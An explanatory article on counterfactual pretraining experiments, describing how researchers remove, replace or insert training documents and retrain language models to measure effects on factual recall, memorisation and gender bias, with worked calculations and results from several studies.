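# Counterfactual pretraining experiments: removing or inserting training data and retraining the language model

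## What a counterfactual pretraining run is and how a fair comparison is built

A counterfactual pretraining experiment tests how a piece of training data affects a language model. Researchers train the model twice, or repeat a stretch of its training, with one planned change to the text between the two runs. If the two models differ by more than chance variation between runs would explain, they attribute the difference to the change. The run with the altered text is called the counterfactual run, or treated run, and the matched run without the change is called its twin.

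The training text of a large model contains billions or trillions of words, and nobody can tell from the finished model which of them led to a given answer. Counterfactual runs offer a direct way to find out. Researchers have used them to study how models come to state facts, follow rules of grammar, repeat passages word for word and favour one gender over another in ambiguous sentences. The method is expensive, and it is easy to get wrong because a change to the training text rarely alters only what the researchers intended.

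### How pretraining works

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a large set of numbers. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, sets the weights by having the model repeatedly predict the next token in a corpus, a collection of documents mostly from the web. Nobody has to label the documents, because the text already contains the correct next token at each point. Lecture slides from Vassar (2025) call the procedure self-supervised for that reason.

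The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p over all positions in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss at a position is 0.69 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 3.2 nats if it gave it a probability of 1 in 25. Log-likelihood, averaged per token, is the same number with the sign reversed, so a higher log-likelihood means a better prediction.

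Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program works out which direction would reduce the loss on a sample of text, called a batch, and moves the weight slightly that way. Each update is called a step. The program averages the errors over the whole batch because weights may fluctuate if each update uses a single item (Wollowski, 2024, *Large Language Models*). The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. It usually rises at the start of a run and falls for the rest.

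For example, the small runs in *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, with 124 million weights. Each step used a batch of 256 rows of 1,024 tokens, so 9,536 steps covered about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. The learning rate peaked at step 200 and then fell to a tenth of its peak. The finished models had a loss of roughly 3.2 nats on text from outside the training set. Commercial models are far larger, but the training loop is the same.

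To repeat part of a run, researchers need a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights at a given step, and the optimizer state. The usual optimizers scale each update using running averages of past gradients, so a restart from the weights alone would immediately depart from the original run, even on identical text. Researchers also need the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, most importantly its initial weights and the order of its data. Two runs with the same seed and data should produce the same model, but they often don't, depending on the hardware and software.

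### Why corpus counts do not show cause

Researchers can also connect data with behaviour by counting, which takes much less compute than retraining. For each fact, they count the documents in a finished model's training corpus that contain both of the fact's terms, such as a country and its capital. They then check whether the model answers correctly more often when this co-occurrence count is high. Many studies have found that it does.

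A high count comes with other differences that could also produce the correlation. "Paris" and "France" appear together in far more documents than the names of a small state and its capital do, but Paris is also a likelier guess for any question about capitals, and more sentences say outright that it is the capital, in more wordings. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, describe the same problem in the study of memorisation. When a finished model can recite a sentence, observers struggle to tell whether the sentence was simple or was repeated in training.

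One response is to correct for the other factors with statistics. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) considered retraining on altered text highly impractical, so in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* they tried to draw causal conclusions from observation alone. They studied BERT and related models, which fill in a blanked-out word, with prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in" followed by a blank. They suspected that the models ignore the word "born" and supply the place that appears most often with the name in the corpus.

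To test this they drew a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities they took to influence which. The graph identifies the confounders, meaning the quantities that affect both the supposed cause X and the outcome Y. If Z stands for the confounders, a standard formula gives the effect of setting X by force, which the notation do(X) expresses:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over all values z.

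This means comparing cases that share the same value of Z, then averaging over the values of Z in proportion to how common they are. For the Obama type of prompt, X was whether an object was the one that appeared most often with the subject in the corpus, and Z was the co-occurrence count, sorted into five bands from at most 1 to more than 1,000. The team compared each most frequent object with the runner-up for the same subject and prompt. To test whether the model relied on frequency alone, they also wrote prompts that keep the pair of names but change the relation, such as "was sold to" in place of "is a product of".

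By this estimate, the object that appeared most often with the subject determined about 18.5 percent of BERT-base's predictions. The tendency to complete a given phrase with its most common object, whatever the subject, had an effect of 12.4 percentage points. Having the exact sentence in the corpus had an effect of only about 3 points.

These figures depend on the graph being complete, because the formula adjusts only for confounders that the researchers identified and measured. If frequent pairs also tend to appear in clearer sentences, and the graph omits clarity, the estimated effect of frequency will include the effect of clarity. Elazar and colleagues call the assumption that nothing is missing strong and untestable, and they leave to later work any analysis of how much a hidden factor could change the results.

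An intervention avoids this problem by setting the count instead of observing it. Researchers decide how many documents state the fact, while its fame and the clarity of its wording stay the same. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in a setting where they knew the truth. Their "languages" came from probabilistic automata, simple machines that produce strings by moving between states with fixed probabilities. One automaton produced either a run of a's, which transformers (the usual design of language models) learn easily, or a string with an odd number of b's, which they find hard. The researchers could adjust how often each kind appeared, but doing so also changed the typical length of strings in the corpus, so a poor score on a corpus with few hard strings had several possible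 explanations.

The team then trained models in two ways. In the observational version, they drew corpora freely from many automata and recorded how often the target occurred. In the causal version, they altered the sampling so that the target occurred an exact number of times, whichever automaton the corpus came from. Observational corpora with a given count come disproportionately from automata that naturally produce that count, and those automata have other peculiarities too. The two sets of curves diverged in all three settings, and in one setting the observational trend was the reverse of the causal one. Natural language is messier than an automaton, so the exact size of the gap does not carry over, but the warning still applies because the bias requires only a count that is correlated with other properties.

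A causal effect in this sense means only that changing the data changed the behaviour by a measured amount. Other causes may also contribute, so the behaviour may persist after one cause is removed.

### What researchers change, and how much they retrain

Experimenters commonly change the data in four ways. Removal drops documents from the corpus. Replacement drops documents and puts other text in their place. Editing keeps a document but changes some of its words. Injection inserts chosen text into the training stream at a known step, usually in place of other text. The inserted text may be entirely new, such as the biography of an invented person.

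How much data to change depends on the question. Editing a few tokens keeps everything else in a document constant, so any effect is easy to interpret, but the edit may be too small to have a measurable effect. Biderman and colleagues (2023) made this kind of edit when they swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in pretraining. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) made a much larger change, removing every document in which the terms of certain factual questions appeared together, about 30 percent of the corpus. A cut that large almost certainly has an effect, but it also changes the mix of topics and the frequency of thousands of unrelated words.

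Retraining from scratch gives the most complete answer because the changed text is missing or present throughout training, but it also takes the most compute. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on 210 billion tokens in *Train Once, Answer All*.

A shorter alternative is to load a checkpoint and repeat a brief stretch of training, perhaps a few hundred steps. Bordt and Pawelczyk call interventions on such intermediate checkpoints continual pretraining experiments. However, the checkpoint already reflects all the training before it. If a fact appeared fifty times earlier in the run, removing it from the next few hundred steps tests only the effect of those steps. The result also doesn't show how much of that effect would remain at the end of training.

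The remaining option is to repeat one late stage in full. Many developers finish pretraining with mid-training, a shorter stage on selected text during which the learning rate falls towards zero. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran this stage for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The stage covers 50 billion tokens. Rerunning the main stage, which covers 4 trillion, was beyond their budget. A late-stage run produces a finished pretrained model, but it measures the effect of text that arrives late, at a low and falling learning rate, in a model that has already trained on a great deal of other text.

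### Select, match, intervene

Researchers designed most of these experiments from scratch. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a general three-stage procedure: researchers select test items, match documents to them, then intervene on those documents and retrain the model.

The procedure needs a series of checkpoints with their optimizer states, the training documents in their exact order, a set of test questions with correct answers, and a metric F such as accuracy. Few developers release all of this. Nadkarni and colleagues worked with the 1-billion and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2. Write Mₜ for the checkpoint at time t and Dₜ for the data that the run processed between the previous checkpoint and this one. The original run and the counterfactual run are then:

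- original: start from Mₜ₋₁, train on Dₜ, reach Mₜ
- counterfactual: start from Mₜ₋₁, train on D′ₜ, reach M′ₜ

D′ₜ is the same data with the planned change. The effect is the difference in F between M′ₜ and Mₜ on the chosen test items.

The first step is to select items, because many questions in a benchmark have no bearing on the hypothesis. If the model never learned a fact, removing the fact's documents cannot suppress it. Nadkarni and colleagues counted a fact as learned at a checkpoint if the model first answered correctly there and kept doing so at every checkpoint up to step 10,000 for the smaller model or step 30,000 for the larger. Requiring continued correct answers filters out lucky guesses. The team then looked for stretches of training in which many facts qualified, since more items allow a finer measurement. These stretches came early, with the smaller model having learned at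 least 80 percent of its eventual items by step 4,000.

The next step is to set a rule for deciding which documents in Dₜ are relevant to the selected items. For simple facts, the rule can be co-occurrence, so any document containing both "Paris" and "France" counts as a match for the question about the French capital. Exam-style questions often have no such pair of names, so the team used two search methods for them. BM25 scores documents by the keywords they share with a query, and Dense Passage Retriever compares numerical representations of the query and the document. The intervention includes every document that matches at least one selected item.

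To suppress learning, Nadkarni and colleagues then replaced the matched documents with unrelated ones from the following stretch of data. To promote learning, they swapped in relevant documents from that later stretch to see whether the model would learn the facts sooner. In a third experiment, on gender bias, they kept the documents but swapped the pronouns in those that mentioned certain professions. In each case they reloaded Mₜ₋₁ with its optimizer state, kept the original learning-rate schedule, and trained for 500 steps on the smaller model or 150 on the larger.

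The procedure is useful mainly because it makes the experimenter's choices explicit, but those choices can still be wrong. If the matching rule is poor, for instance, an otherwise clean experiment will test the wrong documents.

### What can spoil the comparison

If researchers delete 5 percent of a corpus, the treated run has 5 percent less text to train on, and a worse score may simply reflect less training. They can avoid this by replacing the deleted text with the same number of tokens. In Banaei and colleagues' run, the data came in chunks of 4,096 tokens, and each inserted document took up as many chunks as it needed. If a document ended partway through a chunk, tokens from the original chunk filled the rest. Both runs therefore processed the same number of tokens.

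Deleting a document also disturbs the order of the data. A training program typically joins documents end to end and cuts the result into rows of equal length. Removing a 700-token document moves everything after it up by 700 tokens, so every later row begins and ends at a different point. From then on, the two runs differ in their batches as well as in the missing document, and data order has its own effect on loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much loss varied across small groups of 300-million-weight models. The standard deviation was 0.0072 nats when only the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, and 0.0082 when both changed, so order alone produced nearly as much variation as changing both.

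Replacement in place avoids most of the shift. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents, over 96 percent of the substitutes had exactly as many tokens as the originals. The rest were slightly too long, so the researchers moved the remainder of the row to the right and cut off its end. Wei and colleagues inserted their texts between two documents and trimmed the row to its original length. However, the substitute text has content of its own. To insert a 194-token passage, Speck and Shepard had to replace the whole row of 1,024 tokens around it, so the treated run and its twin differed by much more than the passage. To study the passage itself, they compared two treated runs whose rows were identical except for those 194 tokens.

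Leftover copies of a text can also distort the comparison. If the corpus already contains one copy and a researcher inserts four more, the text's dose, the number of times it appears in the training data, is five rather than four. Wei and colleagues searched their corpus of 500 billion tokens for documents that matched any of their planned insertions and removed 7,540 of them, less than 0.002 percent of the total. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of earlier training data for verbatim overlaps of 40 words or more and discarded 156 candidate documents. Neither search would reliably catch paraphrases, and a well-known fact may have thousands. Using recent documents or invented facts reduces the risk of missing copies. Some risk always remains with real, familiar facts, so removal experiments tend to understate how much the documents containing those facts contribute.

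Imperfect matching has a similar result. Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge a sample of the documents their rules had selected. Depending on the test set and the rule, only 9.8 to 61.3 percent contained enough information to answer the question they matched. Many of the others were on the right topic but didn't state the answer. (One of the researchers judged a smaller sample by hand, and the agreement with GPT-5 was moderate.) A rule can also miss documents that do state the fact, for example under another name. So when a model still answers correctly after the intervention, the documents may not have mattered much, or the rule may have missed the important ones. A second, broader rule helps to distinguish these explanations. Nadkarni and colleagues also tried replacing every document that mentioned either of the two names, which changed far more of the data.

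With changes that large, the treated model may be worse at everything. Researchers check for this with control items, which are test questions unrelated to the altered documents. Scores on these items should barely change. If they fall along with scores on the target items, the intervention has damaged the model in general, and the experiment provides little evidence about the facts in question.

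Training on one text also changes the model's predictions on similar texts. This effect will not show up in control items from unrelated subjects. A model trained on several thousand extra physics papers gets better at predicting physics papers in general, including ones it was not trained on. Banaei and colleagues found that, for scientific papers, this general improvement was larger than the effect of including the paper itself. Comparing the treated run directly with its twin on the inserted papers would combine the two effects. To separate them, researchers can hold back some documents from the same source and measure the model's predictions on those as well.

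Those held-back documents are only useful if they resemble the inserted ones, so researchers assign documents to the two groups at random. If they insert the documents that look most suitable, or use old documents for training and new ones for comparison, the groups may differ in difficulty or style from the start. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Banaei and colleagues sorted documents by source, length and how well the starting checkpoint already predicted them, paired neighbouring documents, and randomly chose which document in each pair to insert.

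Finally, training runs differ even when nothing has been changed. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same stretch of training from the same checkpoint on the same data and got different results, which they attribute to the way training splits its arithmetic across many processors. On one set of science questions, chosen because the original 7-billion-parameter run had learned them by that point, unaltered repeats averaged 78 percent correct. If the team had compared the treated run with the original checkpoint, they would have blamed their intervention for losses that also occur without it. Instead, they ran every condition, including the one with the original data, three or five times and compared the averages.

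How many times an experiment needs to be repeated depends on what it measures. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports repeating the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-weight model's training three times, each time on a separate set of data. The average over ten tests stayed between 55.5 and 55.7 percent, but scores on a single test of common sense ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds for 1.3-billion-weight models trained on 100 billion tokens, even with the data order fixed. In *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025), however, training mostly followed the same course from seed to seed, with a few outliers, across fifty runs of models with 14 to 410 million weights. An experiment can still use a single treated run, but a one-point change on one benchmark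 in such a run is weak evidence.

Researchers often make several changes in one training run to learn more from it, but the changes may affect each other. Wei and colleagues inserted copyrighted-style passages, personal data and test questions into the same corpus. To check for interactions, they trained three more models, each with only one of these groups. Bordt and Pawelczyk combined ten experiments in a single run, developed a test for interactions and found them negligible in that run.

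### Gain and within-pair effect

Several of these remedies come together in a simple calculation. Let L(d) be the average log-likelihood per token of a document d. The document's gain, in the notation of Banaei and colleagues, is its log-likelihood in the treated run minus its log-likelihood in the twin:

τ(d) = L_treated(d) − L_twin(d)

For a matched pair, one document went into the treated run and its partner stayed out of both runs. The within-pair effect is the gain of the inserted document minus the gain of its held-out partner, and the estimate for the experiment is the average over all pairs:

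effect = average of [τ(inserted) − τ(held-out)]

Suppose an experiment has two pairs of scientific papers, with the following invented values in nats per token.

| Document | Twin | Treated run | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, inserted | −3.00 | −2.90 | 0.10 |
| Pair A, held out | −3.10 | −3.04 | 0.06 |
| Pair B, inserted | −2.50 | −2.48 | 0.02 |
| Pair B, held out | −2.40 | −2.36 | 0.04 |

In pair A, the effect is 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 nats per token. On average, the treated model gives each token of the inserted paper a probability about 4 percent higher than expected from the shift in the held-out paper. In pair B, the effect is 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02 because the held-out paper gained more than the inserted one. The average effect across the two pairs is 0.01 nats per token.

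Simpler comparisons would have given different answers. Using only the treated model, we might compare the two papers of pair A and find a difference of 0.14, but the inserted paper was already easier by 0.10 for the twin. If we had both models but no held-out papers, we would report the inserted papers' average gain of 0.06. Most of that gain is a general improvement on scientific papers, since the held-out papers gained 0.05 on average without being in either run.

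The coin flips also allow a significance test. If inclusion made no difference, each paper would have gained the same amount however the coin landed, and the opposite result would only have reversed the sign of that pair's effect. With two pairs, the four possible averages are 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03. Two of these are at least as large as the observed 0.01, so this experiment provides no evidence of an effect. With thousands of pairs, the same test can detect a very small average effect, even when many individual pairs show an effect in the opposite direction.

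The estimate depends on the whole set of insertions, because each document's effect is measured in a run that also contains all the others. A paper might have had a different effect if it had been inserted alone. The subtraction also removes shared shifts only on average, because the two papers in a pair may differ in how closely they relate to the rest of the inserted text. To measure the effect of one document by itself, researchers have to change only that document and give up the averaging that makes small effects detectable.

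## Removing the documents that state a fact

If a model can name Dante's birthplace because its training text named it, a model trained without that text should fail to. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first large tests of this idea in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* and found roughly the predicted loss of knowledge. Later teams changed less text, added better controls, and found that models often still answer correctly after the obvious documents are removed. There are several competing explanations for this.

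### From counting documents to deleting them

Kandpal and colleagues first counted the pretraining documents relevant to each question. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they treated a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. They found these documents with an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then tested already trained models on TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25 percent of the questions that had around 10 relevant documents in its training corpus, and more than 55 percent of those with around 10,000.

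Before retraining anything, the team tried to rule out some other explanations. One was that questions about rare facts are harder, but on a second question set, human annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The annotators had a supporting passage in front of them, so this checks how hard the questions are to understand more than how hard the facts are to remember. Another possible explanation was fame, since accuracy also rose with the number of documents that mentioned only the question's entity, or only the answer's. That correlation disappeared among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents.

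For the retraining experiment, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of English web text. They sorted TriviaQA questions into bins by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and drew 100 questions from each bin. Most TriviaQA questions fall in the middle of the range, so sampling by bin ensured that there were enough questions about very rare and very common facts. The team then deleted every document relevant to the sampled questions, which removed 30 percent of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest.

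Deleting the relevant documents made the model much worse at questions that originally had many of them. It made little difference on questions that originally had few, because the models trained with and without the documents both did poorly on those.

Kandpal and colleagues did not replace the deleted text, and they trained each model for only one pass through its corpus. The model trained on the reduced corpus therefore took 30 percent fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. To allow for this, they compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. This is only a partial remedy, because a model with less training would probably do worse on those questions too. Its accuracy would also fall most in the bins where the model trained on the full corpus did well, since accuracy in the other bins was already low. A third model, trained after deleting a random 30 percent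 of the corpus, would have shown how much of the drop came from less training. I suspect it was a small part, because the model was only slightly worse overall, but the experiment did not measure it.

The deletions were also imprecise. The team read one document classed as relevant for each of 300 questions and found that 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, 27 percent contained something useful, and 40 percent had no bearing on it.

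### Replacing documents just before a fact is learned

Nadkarni and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale. They retrained OLMo 2 1B from step 1,500 to 2,000 and from step 2,500 to 3,000, and the 7B version from step 2,000 to 2,150 and from step 3,000 to 3,150. The facts came from ParaRel, a collection of subject-relation-object triples such as (France, capital city, Paris), and the model had to pick the object from a list of candidates. The team targeted between 62 and 367 facts per stretch, all of which the model in the original run first answered correctly at the end of that stretch.

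Under the narrow rule, they replaced documents that contained both the subject and the object of a target fact, which were 0.5 to 4.7 percent of documents. Under the broad rule, they replaced documents that contained either one, which were 17.3 to 43.7 percent. They trained the model five times in each condition.

Under the narrow rule, accuracy fell in all four stretches but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the majority baseline, the score from always choosing the most common answer for a relation. If these facts depended entirely on recent co-occurrences, accuracy should have fallen to that baseline. The broad rule suppressed learning completely in every stretch.

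The broad rule altered between 28 and 53 percent of all tokens, so it might have damaged the model generally. Nadkarni and colleagues used all the other ParaRel facts as controls, and accuracy on those barely changed. This is good evidence against general damage, though the controls include facts the model had not yet learned and so could not lose. A model that loses documents about Paris and France might also do worse because it has read fewer statements about capitals in general. To test this, the team replaced the matched documents with others that expressed the same relation between different names. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with unrelated replacements, so the particular pair of names mattered.

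When the team tried to promote learning instead, the documents they moved forward replaced 1.3 to 9.9 percent of a stretch of training data. Accuracy on the relevant facts rose well above the majority baseline in every case but never reached 100 percent. In the original run, the model answered correctly on all of these facts by the next checkpoint, so something besides the moved documents must have helped it learn them.

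### Questions without a pair of names

The team used three multiple-choice sets. MMLU covers 57 subjects, while OpenBookQA and SciQ contain science questions. The team ranked documents with the keyword method BM25 and with Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), then replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question with low-scoring ones. They trained the model three times per condition. The table gives the percentage of target questions answered correctly.

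| Model and test | Original text | DPR documents replaced | BM25 documents replaced | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8 | 86.0 | 76.0 | 26.9 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 78.0 | 70.2 | 27.6 |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8 | 59.4 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 57.1 | 46.8 | 26.9 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 70.0 | 65.3 | 27.6 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 55.0 | 50.6 | 25.0 |

Accuracy fell in every case but always stayed well above the baseline. The OpenBookQA rows are based on only 47 and 50 questions, so each question changes accuracy by about two percentage points.

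BM25 had the larger effect in all six rows. One reason may be that it finds more relevant documents, since GPT-5 judged its matches relevant more often than DPR's. But BM25 also selected longer documents. In the 1B experiment on SciQ, for example, the BM25 condition replaced 18.9 percent of tokens and the DPR condition 10.3 percent. The comparison fixes the number of documents per question but not the amount of text, so it doesn't show how much of BM25's advantage comes from relevance. In exploratory runs, replacing the 2,000 top-ranked documents per question gave almost the same results as replacing the top 1,000.

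Adding documents worked better in the larger model. Moving forward the documents that BM25 retrieved raised the 7B model's accuracy on SciQ questions it had not yet learned from 11.9 to 59.4 percent, and the 1B model's from 20.4 to 47.1 percent. The starting scores are below chance because the team had picked questions that the original run still got wrong. Accuracy fell only for DPR on OpenBookQA in the 1B model, from 15.2 to 13.6 percent, which is well within the variation between runs.

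### Swapping pronouns

The same method applies to behaviour other than stating facts. Biderman and colleagues had already reduced gender bias in Pythia, a family of open models, by swapping pronouns in the training data late in training. Nadkarni and colleagues tried the swap much earlier, at steps 5,500 to 6,000 for the 1B model and 2,000 to 2,150 for the 7B model.

The researchers measured bias with WinoBias, a set of paired sentences that mention two professions and a pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model has to choose which person the pronoun refers to. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun's gender, and bias is the difference in accuracy between the sentences that fit the stereotype and those that go against it. The researchers selected pairs in which the model was right only on the stereotyped version.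 They then changed every stereotyped pronoun to the other gender in documents that mentioned the professions in those pairs, whether or not the pronoun referred to someone in that profession.

The gap narrowed in both models, for professions stereotyped as male and as female, but more in the 1B model. The edits changed up to 12.1 percent of documents but at most 0.7 percent of tokens, so a small change to the text can have a measurable effect if it targets the right words. The evidence for the 7B model is weaker because it comes from only 29 and 18 sentence pairs.

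### Removing a subject from one language

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed training documents to test whether a model that learned a fact from English text can state it in Persian. Testing an ordinary bilingual model doesn't settle this, because the model may have read the fact in Persian as well.

The team started from an English model with 572 million weights and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English so that the model would retain what it had already learned. They wrote test sentences for 500 facts, each with one correct answer and four wrong ones. The test had a random version, with wrong answers taken from other facts of the same type, and a hard version, with close alternatives such as other large Iranian cities for the birthplace of an Iranian.

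They then trained separate models on different versions of the Persian corpus. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in Persian.

| Persian training text | Persian tokens lost | Hard alternatives | Random alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | n/a | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Full corpus | 0 | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| Without random sentences | 7.79% | 47.2 | 61.4 |
| Without sentences naming subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0 | 54.2 |
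| Without any sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| Subject sentences replaced by neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0 | 35.2 |

The random deletion is the control that Kandpal and colleagues lacked. It removed nearly as much text as deleting all subject sentences did, but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an object from the test. Accuracy hardly changed, so having less training text can't explain the fall from 46.6 to 32.4 percent.

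For the last row, Oji and colleagues tested whether seeing a subject's name in Persian, in sentences with no useful facts, would help the model connect it to what it had learned in English. These sentences seemed to worsen the score, but the order of the last two rows reversed when the test items were phrased as questions and answers. Each condition had one model, and with 500 facts the sampling error on each score is about two percentage points, so I would not rely much on this comparison.

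Some knowledge did transfer from English to Persian. In the model that had never read the subjects' names in Persian, accuracy on hard alternatives was 39.9 percent for facts it got right in English and 24.4 percent for those it got wrong. The gap is unlikely to mean that some facts were just easier in both languages, because it was much smaller in the original English model, at 27.5 against 24.1 percent. Transfer depended heavily on how often the subject appeared in the English corpus. Among facts the model knew in English, accuracy stayed close to the English model's score for subjects with fewer than 1,000 appearances and reached 46 to 51 percent for those with between 100,000 and 10 million.

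### Removing all the names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went much further and removed the names from the whole corpus. A program replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184, but left numbers and dates unchanged. It used the same placeholder for a name throughout a document, so the text still made sense, but nothing connected one document's PERSON184 with the real person. The team trained pairs of models, one on the original text and one on the anonymised text. The models had 135 million to 3 billion weights and were trained on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens. The team then fine-tuned each model on the training portion of each test.

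Without a supporting passage, the anonymised models could answer almost nothing. One comparison used two models with 1.7 billion weights, each trained on 2.5 billion tokens. On a test of simple facts, the model trained on the original text scored 34.7 percent and the model trained on the anonymised text scored 3.9 percent. On a second test, they scored 33.4 and 1.8 percent. The anonymised model could still read a passage and find the answer in it. When given one on the first test, it scored 48.5 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for the model trained on the original text.

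The team also varied the share of names that they replaced. Averaged over the two tests, accuracy without a passage was 34.1 percent with no names replaced, 20.9 percent with half, 9.0 percent with three quarters and 2.9 percent with all. With half replaced, the model kept over 60 percent of its original accuracy, even though only about a quarter of the sentences with two names would have kept both if the program chose names independently. Common facts appear in so many sentences that a model can learn them without most of those sentences. Masking random words at a matching rate left accuracy at 28.7 percent, so general damage to the text accounts for only a small part of the drop.

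The team normally anonymised the test questions too, and a question such as where PERSON74 was born can't be answered without a supporting passage. Part of the collapse therefore comes from the test itself. Cohen and colleagues list the same 2.9 percent for a version with real names in the questions, but they discuss that version only for questions with a supporting passage. A more detailed report of the closed-book result with real names would be useful. The program also missed 10 to 13 percent of names, which the team says were mostly rare, and these were evidently too few to support much recall.

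### Why a model may still answer correctly

After a narrow removal, a model may still answer correctly because it learned the fact from earlier text, the removal missed some statements of the fact, the model can infer it from related facts, or the answer is easy to guess. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and most experiments test a mixture of them.

Nadkarni and colleagues altered one stretch of training and left everything before it unchanged. Cohen and colleagues tested most directly how much that earlier text matters, by taking a model trained on ordinary text and continuing its training on anonymised text. Its accuracy without a passage fell only from 34.1 to 28.5 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for a model trained on anonymised text from the start. The exact gap is uncertain because they don't specify whether this model's questions contained real names. Still, changing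 later text leaves much of the earlier knowledge in place.

Earlier text can't fully explain the OLMo results, because the model got the target facts wrong at the start of each stretch, and removing every mention of either name from that stretch stopped it from learning them. Earlier documents may have brought the model close to the right answer, so that it needed only a few later ones to get there. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest repeating the replacement over several consecutive stretches, which would test this.

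In the Persian experiment, the narrow rule could miss a fact stated across two sentences. If one sentence named Albert Einstein and the next said only that he died in Princeton, the rule would keep both. Oji and colleagues think this explains why accuracy was still 40.0 percent after the narrow removal, compared with 32.4 percent after the broad one. They point out that on facts the model got wrong in English, where transfer from English was unlikely, accuracy was still 30.1 percent after the narrow removal. It was 24.4 percent after the broad one.

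A broader rule removes the missed statements, but it also removes other facts about the subject from which the model might have inferred the answer. Neither this experiment nor the OLMo one can therefore show whether the model learned the answer from missed statements or inferred it from other facts.

Exact wording is easier to search for than facts, but removing it also often fails. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes models with 350 million to 2.8 billion weights.

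In that work, researchers collected passages that a model could complete word for word, removed every training sequence that shared a run of words with them, and retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed some of the passages exactly. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran a similar test on their 1.5-billion-parameter model. They replaced every training sequence that contained any of 1,000 memorised sequences verbatim, but the retrained model could still produce more than 60 percent of the 1,000. Near-copies that differ by a word or two can pass through such filters. Some passages may also be predictable enough for a model to complete without having read them.

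A model can sometimes infer a fact that no document states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and use this to answer other questions. The experiment fine-tuned a capable, already trained model on data built for the purpose, so it shows that such inference is possible but not how often it happens in ordinary pretraining.

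Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, offer a way to look for it in pretraining. They mainly study a model design that lets developers switch off what the model learned from one source. To judge whether this works, they compare it with gold-standard retraining, their term for training a model from scratch without the source. Their largest experiment used about 6 million Wikipedia articles as the sources and a model with 1 billion weights.

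They measured knowledge with the truth ratio:

truth ratio = p(correct answer) ÷ average p(wrong answers)

Each p is the length-adjusted probability of an answer, and the wrong answers are plausible. If the correct answer gets 0.20 and the wrong ones average 0.10, the ratio is 2. The team counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1.

They first separated facts that appeared in several articles from those in only one, using a program that compares meanings and so catches many paraphrases. The retrained model still preferred the right answers for the shared facts, as expected if other articles had taught them. Among facts from a single article, it no longer preferred the right answer for some, which the team calls unique facts, but still did for others, which they call inferred facts.

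The retrained model never saw the article, so this design rules out earlier exposure to it. The design also makes it less likely that other statements of the fact were missed. But the evidence doesn't fully support the label "inferred". The team assigned it to any single-article fact that the retrained model got right, without checking how the model did so. Some of these facts may have been paraphrased elsewhere in text that the program missed. Others may have been easy to guess, since a ratio just above 1 requires only a slight preference for the right answer.

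Nadkarni and colleagues' majority baseline accounts for a model guessing the most common answer for a relation, but not for it guessing from the subject's name. Their test items include the facts that Colchester Community Stadium is owned by Colchester and that the Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari. A model could get these right without having read any document about the stadium or the car.

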